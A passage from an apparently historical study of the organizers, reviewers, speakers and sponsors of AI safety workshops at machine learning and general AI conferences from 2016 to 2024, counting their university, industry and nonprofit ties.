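The security committees remained largely academic. ICML (2019) lists ten organizers. Five of them (Bo Li, Percy Liang, Nicolas Papernot, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt) had run a workshop on the same subject at NIPS in 2017. The other five were Dan Boneh, David Evans, Somesh Jha, Patrick McDaniel and Florian Tramer. Papernot was the only organizer in industry. USENIX's *Nicolas Papernot, Google Brain* describes him as a research scientist at Google Brain who would join the University of Toronto that fall. The university posts of most of the other organizers come from general knowledge.

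Xinyun Chen, Cihang Xie, Ali Shafahi, Bo Li, Ding Zhao, Tom Goldstein and Dawn Song organized the ICLR 2021 workshop. Speaker lists for two other events that year, in visionlist's *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K* (2021) and Su, Dong and colleagues (2021), *A Blessing in Disguise*, place Zhao at Carnegie Mellon and Xie at UC Santa Cruz. Chen, Li, Goldstein and Song are counted as outside industry based on general knowledge. Shafahi's employer at the time is uncertain, so at most one of the seven organizers worked in industry.

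Companies had little involvement in organizing these two workshops, which is somewhat surprising because attacks on deployed models are a commercial problem for them. But computer security was already an established university subject, with senior faculty who could propose a workshop without a company's help.

The Cooperative AI committee was the most evenly mixed. The program, NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI* (2020), confirms most of the organizers' employers:

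- Industry labs: Yoram Bachrach and Thore Graepel (DeepMind), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) and Dario Amodei (OpenAI)
- Universities: Vincent Conitzer (Duke), Allan Dafoe (Oxford), Gillian Hadfield (Toronto) and Sarit Kraus (Bar-Ilan)
- Dual post: Kate Larson (DeepMind and the University of Waterloo)

The program lists no employer for Amodei or Conitzer, so their affiliations here come from general knowledge. Dafoe worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, so his entry has the same existential-risk mark as Evans's. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* page is a poor source for this count because it omits Horvitz and lists some organizers under later jobs. For example, it lists Amodei as chief executive of Anthropic, which did not yet exist.

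Two of the organizers, Hadfield and Kraus, also gave invited talks, which current NeurIPS rules would not allow. The other three invited speakers were James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin and William Isaac of DeepMind. Industry staff held four of the nine organizer seats but gave one of the five talks. At ICLR 2019, too, they made up a larger share of the organizers than of the speakers.

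### The finding that almost every ethics workshop had a company tie

While industry lab staff were joining safety workshop committees, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) criticized the industry's presence at related workshops on ethics and fairness. *The Grey Hoodie Project* compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which had paid for academic research partly to delay regulation. They reported that all but one of the ethics or fairness workshops they examined at NeurIPS had at least one organizer with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. The exception, a 2018 workshop on AI in financial services, included the heads of AI at four large banks.

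For each workshop, they took the organizers' names from its website and searched the web for past and present affiliations. They counted 14 companies as "Big Tech": Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Element AI, Facebook, Google, Huawei, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Samsung and Uber. They settled the list through discussion and a vote that included other people. They left out Sony, Oracle, Netflix and Adobe, among others, which was a cautious choice because a longer list could only have added ties.

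The finding is also hard to repeat because the paper does not list the workshops, give their number or explain how recent a tie had to be, although the authors offer their data on request. Papernot, for example, held a Google fellowship as a doctoral student, worked at Google Brain and then became a professor. Depending on the cutoff, he could count as tied to Google for a few years or for most of his career.

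Judging by their organizers' employers at the time, the NIPS safety workshops of 2016 and 2017 had no organizers from industry labs. Abdalla and Abdalla may not have counted them as ethics and fairness workshops, or may have found earlier ties such as internships. If neither is true, these two workshops would be further exceptions.

"At least one organizer" is also a low threshold. Both the ICML 2019 security committee, with one industry member out of ten, and the ICLR 2019 committee, with four out of eight, meet it.

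### How many ties to expect by chance

Many people in machine learning work for large companies, so most committees would include at least one of them even if companies had no interest in running workshops. If a share *p* of possible organizers have a company tie, and teams of *n* people form without regard to those ties, the chance that a team has at least one member with such a tie is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

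| Share of possible organizers with a tie | Team of 4 | Team of 5 | Team of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 41% | 57% |
| 30% | 76% | 83% | 94% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% | over 99% |

Thirteen of the 44 ICLR 2019 reviewers had a post at a company on Abdalla and Abdalla's list, which suggests that 30% is a reasonable starting point. This count treats DeepMind as part of Google, includes Cemgil and excludes the reviewer from Bosch. The figure is rough, because the committee was half DeepMind staff and may have known more industry researchers than most committees did. But it counts only current jobs, and including recent ones would raise it.

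If each organizer had a 30% chance of having a recent tie, about three in 20 five-person teams would have none. At 50%, fewer than one in 20 would. Finding only one team without a tie is therefore unremarkable if recent ties are common, but it might be surprising if they are not. Testing this properly would require the number of workshops and the size of their teams.

A better comparison comes from Abdalla and Abdalla, who looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Among those with known funding sources who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had received money directly from a listed company. The share was the same among AI faculty in general, at 48 of 83.

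A broader measure that also counts past jobs and funding received as a student gives 97% for ethics researchers and 88% for AI faculty. That comparison is less reliable because the paper reports 75 AI faculty with such ties, but its figures for the four universities add up to only 61.

The high base rate of company ties across the field is good evidence against the claim that companies singled out ethics workshops, but it supports the broader complaint that these ties are everywhere in the field.

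### From a tie to influence

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that a company can use its place on a workshop's committee to set the agenda and steer which questions researchers ask. An organizer's employment at a company is not enough to show that this happened. The organizer would also have to favour the employer's interests, deliberately or not, and that would have to change the workshop.

There is some evidence that companies restrict what their researchers can say. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) cites Google's attempt to suppress a paper by Timnit Gebru and others on the risks of large language models. It also cites a survey of 60 people involved in FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, in which one participant said that some questions are difficult to ask inside a company.

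Medicine offers stronger evidence that sponsorship affects results. Young and colleagues describe two studies of professional meetings in which every industry-sponsored contribution favoured the sponsor. They add that even when each sponsored study is sound, the published work as a whole can be skewed because unfavourable results never appear. Similar bias at a workshop would be hard to detect from its program, because the program doesn't list the talks that the organizers didn't invite.

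The ICLR 2019 call for papers was broader than those from the university-led committees of 2016 and 2017, which is some evidence against the idea that company organizers steer workshops away from awkward subjects. The organizers invited papers on privacy and on unfairness in hiring, lending and criminal justice, and they accepted Clark and Hadfield's paper on regulating AI developers. Like the earlier calls, the 2019 call presented safety mainly as a set of technical problems, the outlook that Abdalla and Abdalla associate with large companies.

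Many university researchers also have company funding, so this comparison does not separate people with ties to companies from people without them. If most of the field has such ties, a suitable comparison group may be hard to find.

Cooperative AI is the clearest case of company researchers setting an agenda. Graepel and Dafoe opened the workshop with a talk on the ideas in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). Seven of that paper's eight authors held posts at DeepMind, and four of the eight were organizers. At least seven were among the workshop's 49 reviewers, and DeepMind was one of three sponsors. The commercial benefit to the company is less clear. Negotiation, trust and team formation were academic subjects long before DeepMind existed, and at least five of the 26 papers that the Cooperative AI Foundation lists deal with how machines can learn what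 people want.

There is also a practical case for having company researchers on these committees. Young and colleagues criticize companies' role at FAccT but acknowledge its intended benefit of connecting research findings with design decisions that affect billions of people. Company staff may be best placed to apply the results of safety workshops.

Good Ventures' *International Conference on Learning Representations* records a $3,000 grant for the ICLR 2021 workshop. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant under its program on risks from advanced AI. The money paid for two prizes and for conference registrations (ICLR, 2021). It seems to have done little to steer the workshop towards risks from advanced AI. The $1,000 best paper prize went to researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI for a method of making federated learning (training one model across many separate devices) fairer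 and more robust.

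## From 2019: safety engineers run a separate series at AAAI and IJCAI

In January 2019, a little over three months before the ICLR workshop in New Orleans, a different group of organizers held the first SafeAI workshop at AAAI in Honolulu. Four of its five organizers then ran AISafety that August at IJCAI (the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence) in Macao. Both conferences cover all of AI, not only machine learning. By August 2024 there had been five SafeAI and six AISafety workshops. Both series qualify as safety workshops based on their titles and calls for papers, but we count their organizer seats separately from those at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR.

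The AISafety organizers started from safety engineering, the discipline of showing that aircraft, trains, cars and industrial plants are safe enough to use. Safety engineers often write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular purpose. A regulator or independent body may then certify the system. In their 2019 call, the organizers argued that the assumptions behind this approach do not hold for systems that learn and that act in the physical world with growing autonomy.

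### The 2019 committees

| Organizer | Employer | SafeAI, January | AISafety, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huáscar Espinoza | CEA (French public research agency) | Yes | Yes |
| Xiaowei Huang | University of Liverpool | Yes | Yes |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Polytechnic University of Valencia | Yes | Yes |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | University of Cambridge (CSER) | Yes | Yes |
| Mauricio Castillo-Effen | Lockheed Martin | Yes | No |
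| Han Yu | Nanyang Technological University | No | Yes |
| Freddy Lecue | Thales | No | Yes |
| Cynthia Chen | University of Hong Kong | No | Yes |
| Richard Mallah | Future of Life Institute | No | Yes |

These names and employers come from the title pages of *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) and *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019). The title pages list editors, but both lists match the organizing committees in the calls for papers, so the editors of later volumes are a reasonable guide to who organized those workshops.

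University researchers held eight of the 13 seats, CEA held two, and Lockheed Martin, Thales and a safety nonprofit held one each. Lockheed Martin and Thales build defence and aerospace systems, which need approval before use. Nobody came from an AI company such as DeepMind or OpenAI, although DeepMind staff made up half the ICLR committee that spring.

Lockheed Martin may have joined SafeAI late. One version of the SafeAI call names the other four organizers but not Lockheed Martin's Castillo-Effen. That version is probably the earlier draft, because it links to AAAI's 2018 formatting kit, while the version that names him links to the 2019 kit.

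### Certification and reward hacking in one call

The organizers of SafeAI asked for papers on standards, certification and runtime monitoring, subjects familiar to safety engineers. They also asked for papers on reward hacking, scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check) and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Few engineers at a car manufacturer would have used those terms in 2019. The organizers said they wanted to connect short-term with long-term issues and industry with academia.

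Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) warned in their opening slides for the 2020 workshop, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, that one could probably criticize any of the day's papers harshly for missing something important. They asked for constructive criticism and said the field had to be "voraciously interdisciplinary" to be useful. The format encouraged such criticism, at least in the editions whose organizers published a summary. Authors gave short talks, a discussant reviewed the session's papers in front of the audience, and a group debate followed.

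The first speakers came from government, industry and universities. According to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a keynote on assured autonomy, and Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova gave one on AI with ethical limits. Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain spoke on adversarial robustness, and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London spoke on verifying agents controlled by neural networks.

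Later speakers came more often from companies that build physical systems. In 2021 a researcher from Thales and one from the carmaker Renault gave a joint talk on tools for trustworthy AI. In 2023 Martin Rothfelder of Siemens described research on driverless regional trains, and a panel from Thales, the car parts supplier Valeo and CEA discussed Confiance.ai, a French research program on trustworthy AI. The series still covered long-term safety that year, when Stuart Russell and Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley and Song-Chun Zhu, who works in Beijing, held a panel on AGI and alignment.

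### What CSER and the Future of Life Institute gained

CSER said it co-organized SafeAI in 2019 to bring safety into the wider field and to give researchers somewhere to publish, the same two reasons it had given for sponsoring the NIPS workshop in 2016. The second reason has more force here because SafeAI and AISafety published formal proceedings, whereas the organizers of SafeML, the ICLR 2019 workshop, said in their call that there would be none. An accepted SafeAI paper was therefore a citable publication, which matters to researchers whose universities judge them on publications.

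Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hernández-Orallo, both of CSER, helped run the 2019 workshop and also submitted a paper to it. Their survey of safety-relevant characteristics of AI systems, written with two colleagues, was one of five candidates for best paper. The prize went to a team from IBM Research for a method of detecting hidden backdoors in neural networks. In 2021 the same two organizers presented a poster at SafeAI with John Burden. The NeurIPS rules for 2026 would forbid both submissions.

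CSER also sponsored AISafety 2019 and named both Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hernández-Orallo as committee members in its notice about the workshop. Hernández-Orallo worked in Valencia, so a count by employer gives CSER one seat and leaves out its connection to him.

The organizers give no separate reason in the calls or proceedings for the Future of Life Institute's involvement, so what the institute gained has to be inferred from Mallah's role. He had a say in the topics, speakers and papers of a workshop whose other organizers mostly came from outside the institute's usual circle, and he served on all ten committees from August 2019 to August 2024. The ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR committees described above for 2019 to 2021 had no such member, so the first lasting nonprofit seat was at the general AI conferences.

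### Eight people held most of the seats

| Edition | University | Company | Safety nonprofit | Other institute or government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2019 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| AISafety 2019 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| SafeAI 2020 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| AISafety 2020 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| SafeAI 2021 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| AISafety 2021 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| SafeAI 2022 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
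| AISafety 2022 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| SafeAI 2023 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| AISafety 2023 (joint with Safe RL) | 9 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| AISafety 2024 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 56 | 13 | 10 | 16 | 95 |

"Company" here means any company, because the lists do not always show whether someone worked in a research arm. The lists also don't give academic ranks, so all university seats count as "rank unknown". The employers for AISafety 2022 come from the volumes before and after it.

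Eighteen people filled the 95 seats, and eight of them held 78. Yu and Lecue left after one edition. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2020)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo et al., 2020) lists the eight who became the core: Castillo-Effen, Chen, Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo, Huang, Mallah, Ó hÉigeartaigh and John McDermid of the University of York. The same eight ran the next two workshops, according to the title page of *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020* (Espinoza, McDermid et al., 2020) and the summary *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo et al., 2021). Seven of them were still organizing in 2024.

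Ó hÉigeartaigh's departure mattered most for the link with existential-risk research. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (SafeAI 2022)* (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022) lists him for February, but *The IJCAI-ECAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2022) does not list him for July. No other Cambridge researcher took his place.

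CEA remained represented among the organizers even when individuals moved. Gabriel Pedroza of CEA joined in 2021. By then, Espinoza had moved to ECSEL, a European Union partnership that funds electronics research. Pedroza's name comes first on the lists from 2022, which suggests he had taken over the lead. He later moved to ANSYS, an engineering software company, and Fabio Arnez of CEA joined in 2024.

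In 2023 AISafety combined its program with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning, which seems to explain why its committee had 14 members that year. Safe RL's *AI Safety* explains that each side kept its own committee and handled its own submissions. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 names on its title page, five of which appear in no other edition. One is Nikolaos Matragkas of CEA, and the other four seem to be the Safe RL team. Without those four, the committee had ten members, the same number as the following year and two more than the machine learning conferences currently allow.

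New committee members had usually taken part in another way first. McDermid gave the invited talk at AISafety 2019 and was an organizer six months later. Andreas Theodorou co-wrote a paper for that workshop, reviewed for SafeAI in 2021 and joined the committee in 2023. Arnez was an additional reviewer in 2021 and an author in 2023. This is a sensible way to find people who will do the work, but it tends to limit new members to people the committee already knows.

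### Reviewers from car and aircraft companies

The organizers published full lists of reviewers and their employers for at least three editions. The table leaves out reviewers who were also organizers that year and three other reviewers from 2021 who were listed without employers.

| Workshop | University | Company | Other institute or government | Dual post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2019, for comparison | 28 (64%) | 13 (30%) | 2 (5%) | 1 | 44 |
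| SafeAI 2021 | 21 (45%) | 15 (32%) | 10 (21%) | 1 | 47 |
| SafeAI 2023 | 20 (38%) | 17 (32%) | 15 (28%) | 1 | 53 |
| AISafety 2024 | 14 (34%) | 14 (34%) | 12 (29%) | 1 | 41 |

A few classifications are debatable. Brian Tse, whom the 2021 and 2023 lists describe as an affiliate of the University of Oxford, counts as a university researcher. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with a broader purpose than reducing risk, counts under other institutes. Reclassifying either would change a category's share by about two percentage points.

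Companies supplied about a third of the reviewers in both communities, but they were mostly different companies. Eleven of the 13 industry reviewers at ICLR 2019 worked at DeepMind, OpenAI or Google Brain. At SafeAI 2021, only Victoria Krakovna worked at one of these labs. Other reviewers included staff of Renault, an Airbus subsidiary, the car parts maker DENSO, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Intel, and the safety consultancy Adelard.

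The other large difference is that between 21% and 29% of the reviewers here come from public research institutes and government agencies, compared with 5% at ICLR. These organizations include CEA, Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and, from 2023, NASA's Ames Research Center.

Reviewers changed more than organizers did, though many returned. Of the 47 people who reviewed for SafeAI in 2021, 26 did so again in 2023 (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*). Thirty of AISafety's 41 reviewers in 2024 had reviewed for SafeAI in 2023, so the two series evidently drew on the same pool. Several of the people best known for work on long-term risk dropped out. Krakovna was no longer listed by 2023, nor were Russell and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville by 2024.

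### Speakers and authors in both communities

None of the 18 organizers served on any of the ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR committees described earlier. The two communities had contact through speakers, authors and reviewers.

| Person | At SafeAI or AISafety | At the machine learning conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Goodfellow | Speaker, 2019 | Speaker, NIPS 2016 and 2017, ICLR 2019 |
| Victoria Krakovna | Author, 2019; reviewer, 2021 | Organizer, ICLR 2019 |
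| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Author, 2019 and 2023 | Organizer, 2016 and 2017; speaker, ICLR 2019 |
| Satinder Singh | Author, 2019 | Speaker, NIPS 2017 |
| Vincent Conitzer | Speaker, 2023 | Organizer, Cooperative AI, NeurIPS 2020 |
| Anqi Liu | Organizer, apparently for Safe RL, 2023 | Short talk, NIPS 2017 |

Rossi does not belong in the table because she was not an organizer or listed speaker at the NIPS workshops of 2016 and 2017 or at ICLR 2019. She was a keynote speaker and regular reviewer in this series, but her link to the other community was indirect, through papers on value alignment.

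The two groups had the most contact at AISafety 2019. Krakovna co-wrote two of the 20 papers listed in dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*, one on penalizing an agent for side effects and the other on using causal diagrams to compare proposals for safe AGI. Hadfield-Menell co-wrote a third, on agents that act conservatively. All three were in a session on reinforcement learning safety. The next session, on autonomous vehicles, included work on whether a car's vision system can detect when its output is uncertain.

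At least seven of those 20 papers dealt with value alignment, side effects, corrupted rewards or AGI. None of the eight papers accepted for 2024 did, judging by their titles in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The 2024 subjects included faulty hardware, mislabelled training data and detecting text written by AI. The organizers had not narrowed the call for papers, which still covered how a system's generality affects its risk, so alignment researchers were probably sending their papers elsewhere.

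### The latest editions

AISafety 2024, held in Jeju, South Korea, received 11 submissions, compared with 48 for SafeAI in 2023 and 44 in 2021. The drop may partly reflect the change of conference, since AAAI and IJCAI draw different crowds. Even so, 11 is very few compared with the roughly 92 submissions expected at the average ICLR workshop in 2025. In one keynote, Konstantin Dmitriev discussed aviation rules for machine learning and worked through a certification case from start to finish.

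No later edition of either series has turned up. IJCAI's list of workshops for Montreal in 2025 doesn't include AISafety, but the list may be incomplete because its numbering has gaps. SafeAI's website still advertises the 2023 workshop at AAAI.

Both conferences have continued to host workshops on safety. AAAI's 2025 program included one on datasets and evaluators of AI safety, and a team announced the first IJCAI workshop on Safe Physical AI for August 2026. That workshop is about robots and other systems that act in the physical world, a subject close to the problem the AISafety organizers described in their call seven years earlier.

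## 2022: a safety nonprofit's director helps run a NeurIPS workshop

On December 9, 2022, NeurIPS hosted an online workshop on machine learning safety. One of its five organizers, Dan Hendrycks, directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Two MIRI researchers at ICML 2016 had been the only safety nonprofit employees on the ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR committees described earlier.

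### Five organizers and two employers

| Organizer | Employer on the day | Sector |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | Safety nonprofit |
| Victoria Krakovna | DeepMind | Industry lab |
| Nicholas Carlini | Google | Industry lab |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley, faculty | University |
| Jacob Steinhardt | UC Berkeley, faculty | University |

NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* lists the five names without employers. Hendrycks's position comes from his own biography, and the other four people's employers come from general knowledge.

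In *ML Safety*, an undated talk announcement, Hendrycks says he is the center's director and recently received his doctorate from Berkeley, where Song and Steinhardt advised him. The announcement's heading still places him at Berkeley, so anyone relying on the heading would count three organizers from universities and none from a nonprofit.

Three of the five organizers were the nonprofit's director and his two former doctoral advisers, so the nonprofit's place on the committee came out of a university group. The other two worked for two companies owned by Alphabet. The committee was one of the most mixed by sector up to that date, but most of its members already knew each other. Krakovna had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which gave the committee a second tie to a safety nonprofit.

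The workshop's program followed *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which Hendrycks, Carlini and Steinhardt wrote with John Schulman of OpenAI. The paper divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and the workshop used the same four headings. The Cooperative AI organizers had also built a NeurIPS workshop around their own paper two years earlier.

### Six speakers with university posts

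| Speaker | Employer | Subject of the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharon Li | University of Wisconsin–Madison | Handling data that differ from the training data |
| Bo Li | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Making models more trustworthy by adding reasoning |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford University | Aligning robots' representations with people |
| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | Why specifications fail |
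| David Bau | Northeastern University | Editing a model's knowledge directly |
| Sam Bowman | New York University and Anthropic | What AI safety is about |

The information about these employers also comes from general knowledge. Bowman is difficult to classify because he held two posts on the day of the workshop. He was a professor at New York University and was spending the 2022–23 academic year at Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021. He later joined Anthropic's staff, so anyone counting speakers from a more recent biography would wrongly list him as an industry speaker.

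All six invited speakers held university posts, compared with two of the five organizers. None of the speakers came from a safety nonprofit. Even if Bowman is counted as an industry speaker, companies supplied only one of the speakers but two of the organizers. The ICLR 2019 and Cooperative AI workshops had the same imbalance.

Judging by their titles, the talks covered robustness, monitoring and alignment, but none was mainly about the fourth heading, systemic safety, which means using machine learning to reduce wider risks such as cyberattacks. Bowman's title, "What's the deal with AI safety?", suggests that the organizers expected newcomers. Each speaker had half an hour, and all six were invited to join a 55-minute panel at the end.

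The accepted posters covered an even wider range of topics. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate argued that a single reward score cannot express some natural goals. Other authors fooled object detectors with printed patches, tested a filter meant to block explicit pictures from an image generator, or surveyed about 1,000 US workers on how society should settle moral disagreements.

### What each audience read

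On the conference website, the organizers said that "long-term and long-tail safety risks" would become more important as machine learning spread. A long-tail risk is an unlikely event with severe consequences. They had used almost the same phrase in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Their website description did not mention existential risk, meaning a threat of human extinction or permanent collapse.

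In an announcement to people already concerned about existential risk, they put that risk first. They wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasize and explicitly discuss it. They listed the same four areas but gave different reasons for some of them.

| Area | For the conference | For readers concerned about existential risk |
|---|---|---|
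| Robustness | Coping with adversaries and highly unusual situations | Resisting adversaries |
| Monitoring | Detecting anomalies, misuse and unintended functions | Also understanding the goals of advanced AI, and finding behaviour that stays hidden until certain conditions occur |
| Alignment | Building models that safely pursue human values that are hard to specify | Also preventing unintended subgoals, and keeping systems open to correction |
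| Systemic safety | Using machine learning against cyberattacks, to help cooperation and to improve public servants' decisions | Similar uses, presented as a response to governance risks |

The organizers also explained to the second audience how academic workshops operate, evidently assuming that these readers knew the arguments about risk but might never have submitted a paper to a machine learning conference. The conference audience needed an explanation of those arguments instead, and the website gave little of it.

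A researcher could therefore read the conference page and submit ordinary robustness work without thinking about extinction. One accepted poster, by Sumyeong Ahn, Jongwoo Ko and Se-Young Yun, was on "long-tailed recognition", the standard name for classifying images when some categories have few examples. The long tail in their work was the rare categories in a dataset, whereas the organizers had used the phrase for rare disasters.

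The organizers offered $100,000 in paper prizes, and they had to tell authors that half of it was for explaining how their work related to existential risk. The difference in wording therefore looks more like an effort to use terms familiar to each audience than an attempt to hide the workshop's purpose. The 2016 NIPS workshop also had two descriptions, one from its organizers and one about AI safety from its sponsor, CSER. In 2022 the organizers wrote both descriptions themselves.

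### How far the claim to be first holds up

The evidence supports the claim about emphasis better than the claim about explicit discussion. The organizers of the ICML 2016, NIPS 2017 and ICLR 2019 workshops all touched on long-term safety, but none seems to have made existential risk a named theme.

The SafeAI workshops are a closer precedent because their organizers had asked for papers on AGI, but they took place at AAAI, so a claim about machine learning conferences doesn't cover them. *SafeAI 2022* also opens with more familiar engineering concerns. It presents safety as a design principle and describes trade-offs between levels of safety, ethical standards and liability.

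Conference programs record only titles and abstracts, so it is harder to establish whether participants had explicitly discussed existential risk before. Several speakers at the 2017 workshop worked on long-term safety, and existential risk could easily have come up in their talks or in conversation. The organizers were probably right that nobody had given existential risk such prominence in a workshop at one of these conferences, but they were not the first to bring long-term safety there.

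### Why the Center for AI Safety wanted workshops

In a 2022 job advertisement, the Center for AI Safety said its mission was to promote "safety and x-risk [existential risk] in the broader ML community". It wanted most machine learning researchers to know the arguments for risks from AI, and a significant proportion to work directly on safety. Its methods included workshops, competitions, fellowships and summer programs.

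These aims explain why the center would go to NeurIPS instead of holding its own meeting. At a conference, organizers can reach researchers who came for other reasons, while a private meeting mainly attracts people who are already interested. In *CAIS Field Building*, which lists the 2022 workshop as a past project, the Center for AI Safety adds that AI safety is too large a challenge for any single lab and that it wants to lower the barriers to entry.

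Its interest in established researchers shows most clearly in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), an analysis based on models built for the center. The analysts measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years, each roughly a year's work on adversarial robustness by a research scientist of average ability. They weighted people by role, counting a professor as ten scientists and a current doctoral student as a tenth of one.

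| Program | Cost | Estimated benefit in quality-adjusted years | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS ML Safety workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| The same workshop on a smaller budget (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Funding one doctoral student for five years (hypothetical) | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Under these weights, persuading one professor to move slightly towards safety is worth as much as persuading 100 doctoral students to do the same while they are still students. The workshop could reach many established researchers cheaply, so it scores well even if each changed direction only a little.

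The estimates are weak evidence of what the workshop achieved and more useful as a record of the center's priorities. The analysts relied on practitioners' beliefs about how participants' research would change and on the center's own view of which research matters. They acknowledge that the choice between two plausible views of which research matters could change the result more than a thousandfold. They also modelled the workshop as if it had not yet happened, instead of following its participants' later papers.

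The analysts rated the social, a cheaper, informal gathering at the conference, almost nine times as cost-effective as the workshop, although they thought it would be harder to expand. *NeurIPS 2022*, a list of events at the conference, names Krueger, one of the workshop's invited speakers, and Orpheus Lummis as organizers of the ML Safety social.

### The center's later events

The center continued with socials more regularly than with workshops:

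- **2022**: It funded three best paper awards on robustness at ECCV, the European Conference on Computer Vision. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* reproduces the description of a $1,433,000 Open Philanthropy grant to the center, part of which supported a workshop on adversarial robustness. This may have been the ECCV event.
- **2023**: It helped organize socials at ICML and NeurIPS, each with roughly 300 researchers, and a NeurIPS competition on finding hidden behaviour in models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), its review of the year, mentions no workshop at a machine learning conference.
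- **2024**: It ran a NeurIPS workshop on the safety of AI agents, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). The workshop received 51 submissions and accepted 34. The center also held socials at ICML and ICLR.
- **2025**: It organized a social at NeurIPS with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, including a panel on the safety of agents.

The 2024 workshop was almost certainly NeurIPS's *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents*, which matches the center's description. Its six organizers were Alexander Pan, Kimin Lee, Bo Li, Karthik Narasimhan, Dawn Song and Isabelle Barrass. Hendrycks, the center's director, was not among them, so a search for his name would miss a workshop the center said it ran.

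### Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning

Another team held an online NeurIPS workshop, *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, on the same day in 2022. Its organizers say they wanted to connect research on security, privacy, fairness, ethics and game theory. They also hoped to prepare researchers to reduce the risk of unintended behaviour in sophisticated models, which overlaps with the ML Safety workshop's work on monitoring. Their main concern was harm to society from present systems, so the workshop is included here only as a comparison.

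Its six organizers had no link to a safety nonprofit through their employers. The posts below come from general knowledge:

- **University**: Huan Zhang (Carnegie Mellon), Linyi Li (Illinois, student) and Bo Li (Illinois, faculty)
- **Dual post**: Zico Kolter (Carnegie Mellon and Bosch), Anima Anandkumar (Caltech and Nvidia) and Chaowei Xiao (Arizona State and Nvidia)

Xiao's entry is the least certain, because he moved from Nvidia to a university at about that time. Both committees had links to companies. The ML Safety team included full-time staff of DeepMind and Google, while this team included professors with second jobs at a chipmaker and an engineering company. A count by sector also leaves out a similarity between the two teams, since Linyi Li was Bo Li's doctoral student.

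This team described its workshop as the first attempt to bridge the gap between its chosen communities. That claim is weaker than the ML Safety organizers' claim to be first, because the organizers of a 2021 ICML workshop on socially responsible machine learning had already set out to connect researchers in security, privacy, fairness and ethics. Only the inclusion of game theory seems to be new. Five of the six 2022 organizers, as well as Song, had also been on the 12-person committee for ICLR's *Socially Responsible Machine Learning* workshop that spring.

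No one organized both December workshops, but Bo Li helped run one and spoke at the other. Sadigh gave a talk at the ML Safety workshop and is listed as a panelist at the other in NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022). The two programs began 15 minutes apart, so few people can have followed both live.

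## 2023 to 2026: more workshops and more mixed committees

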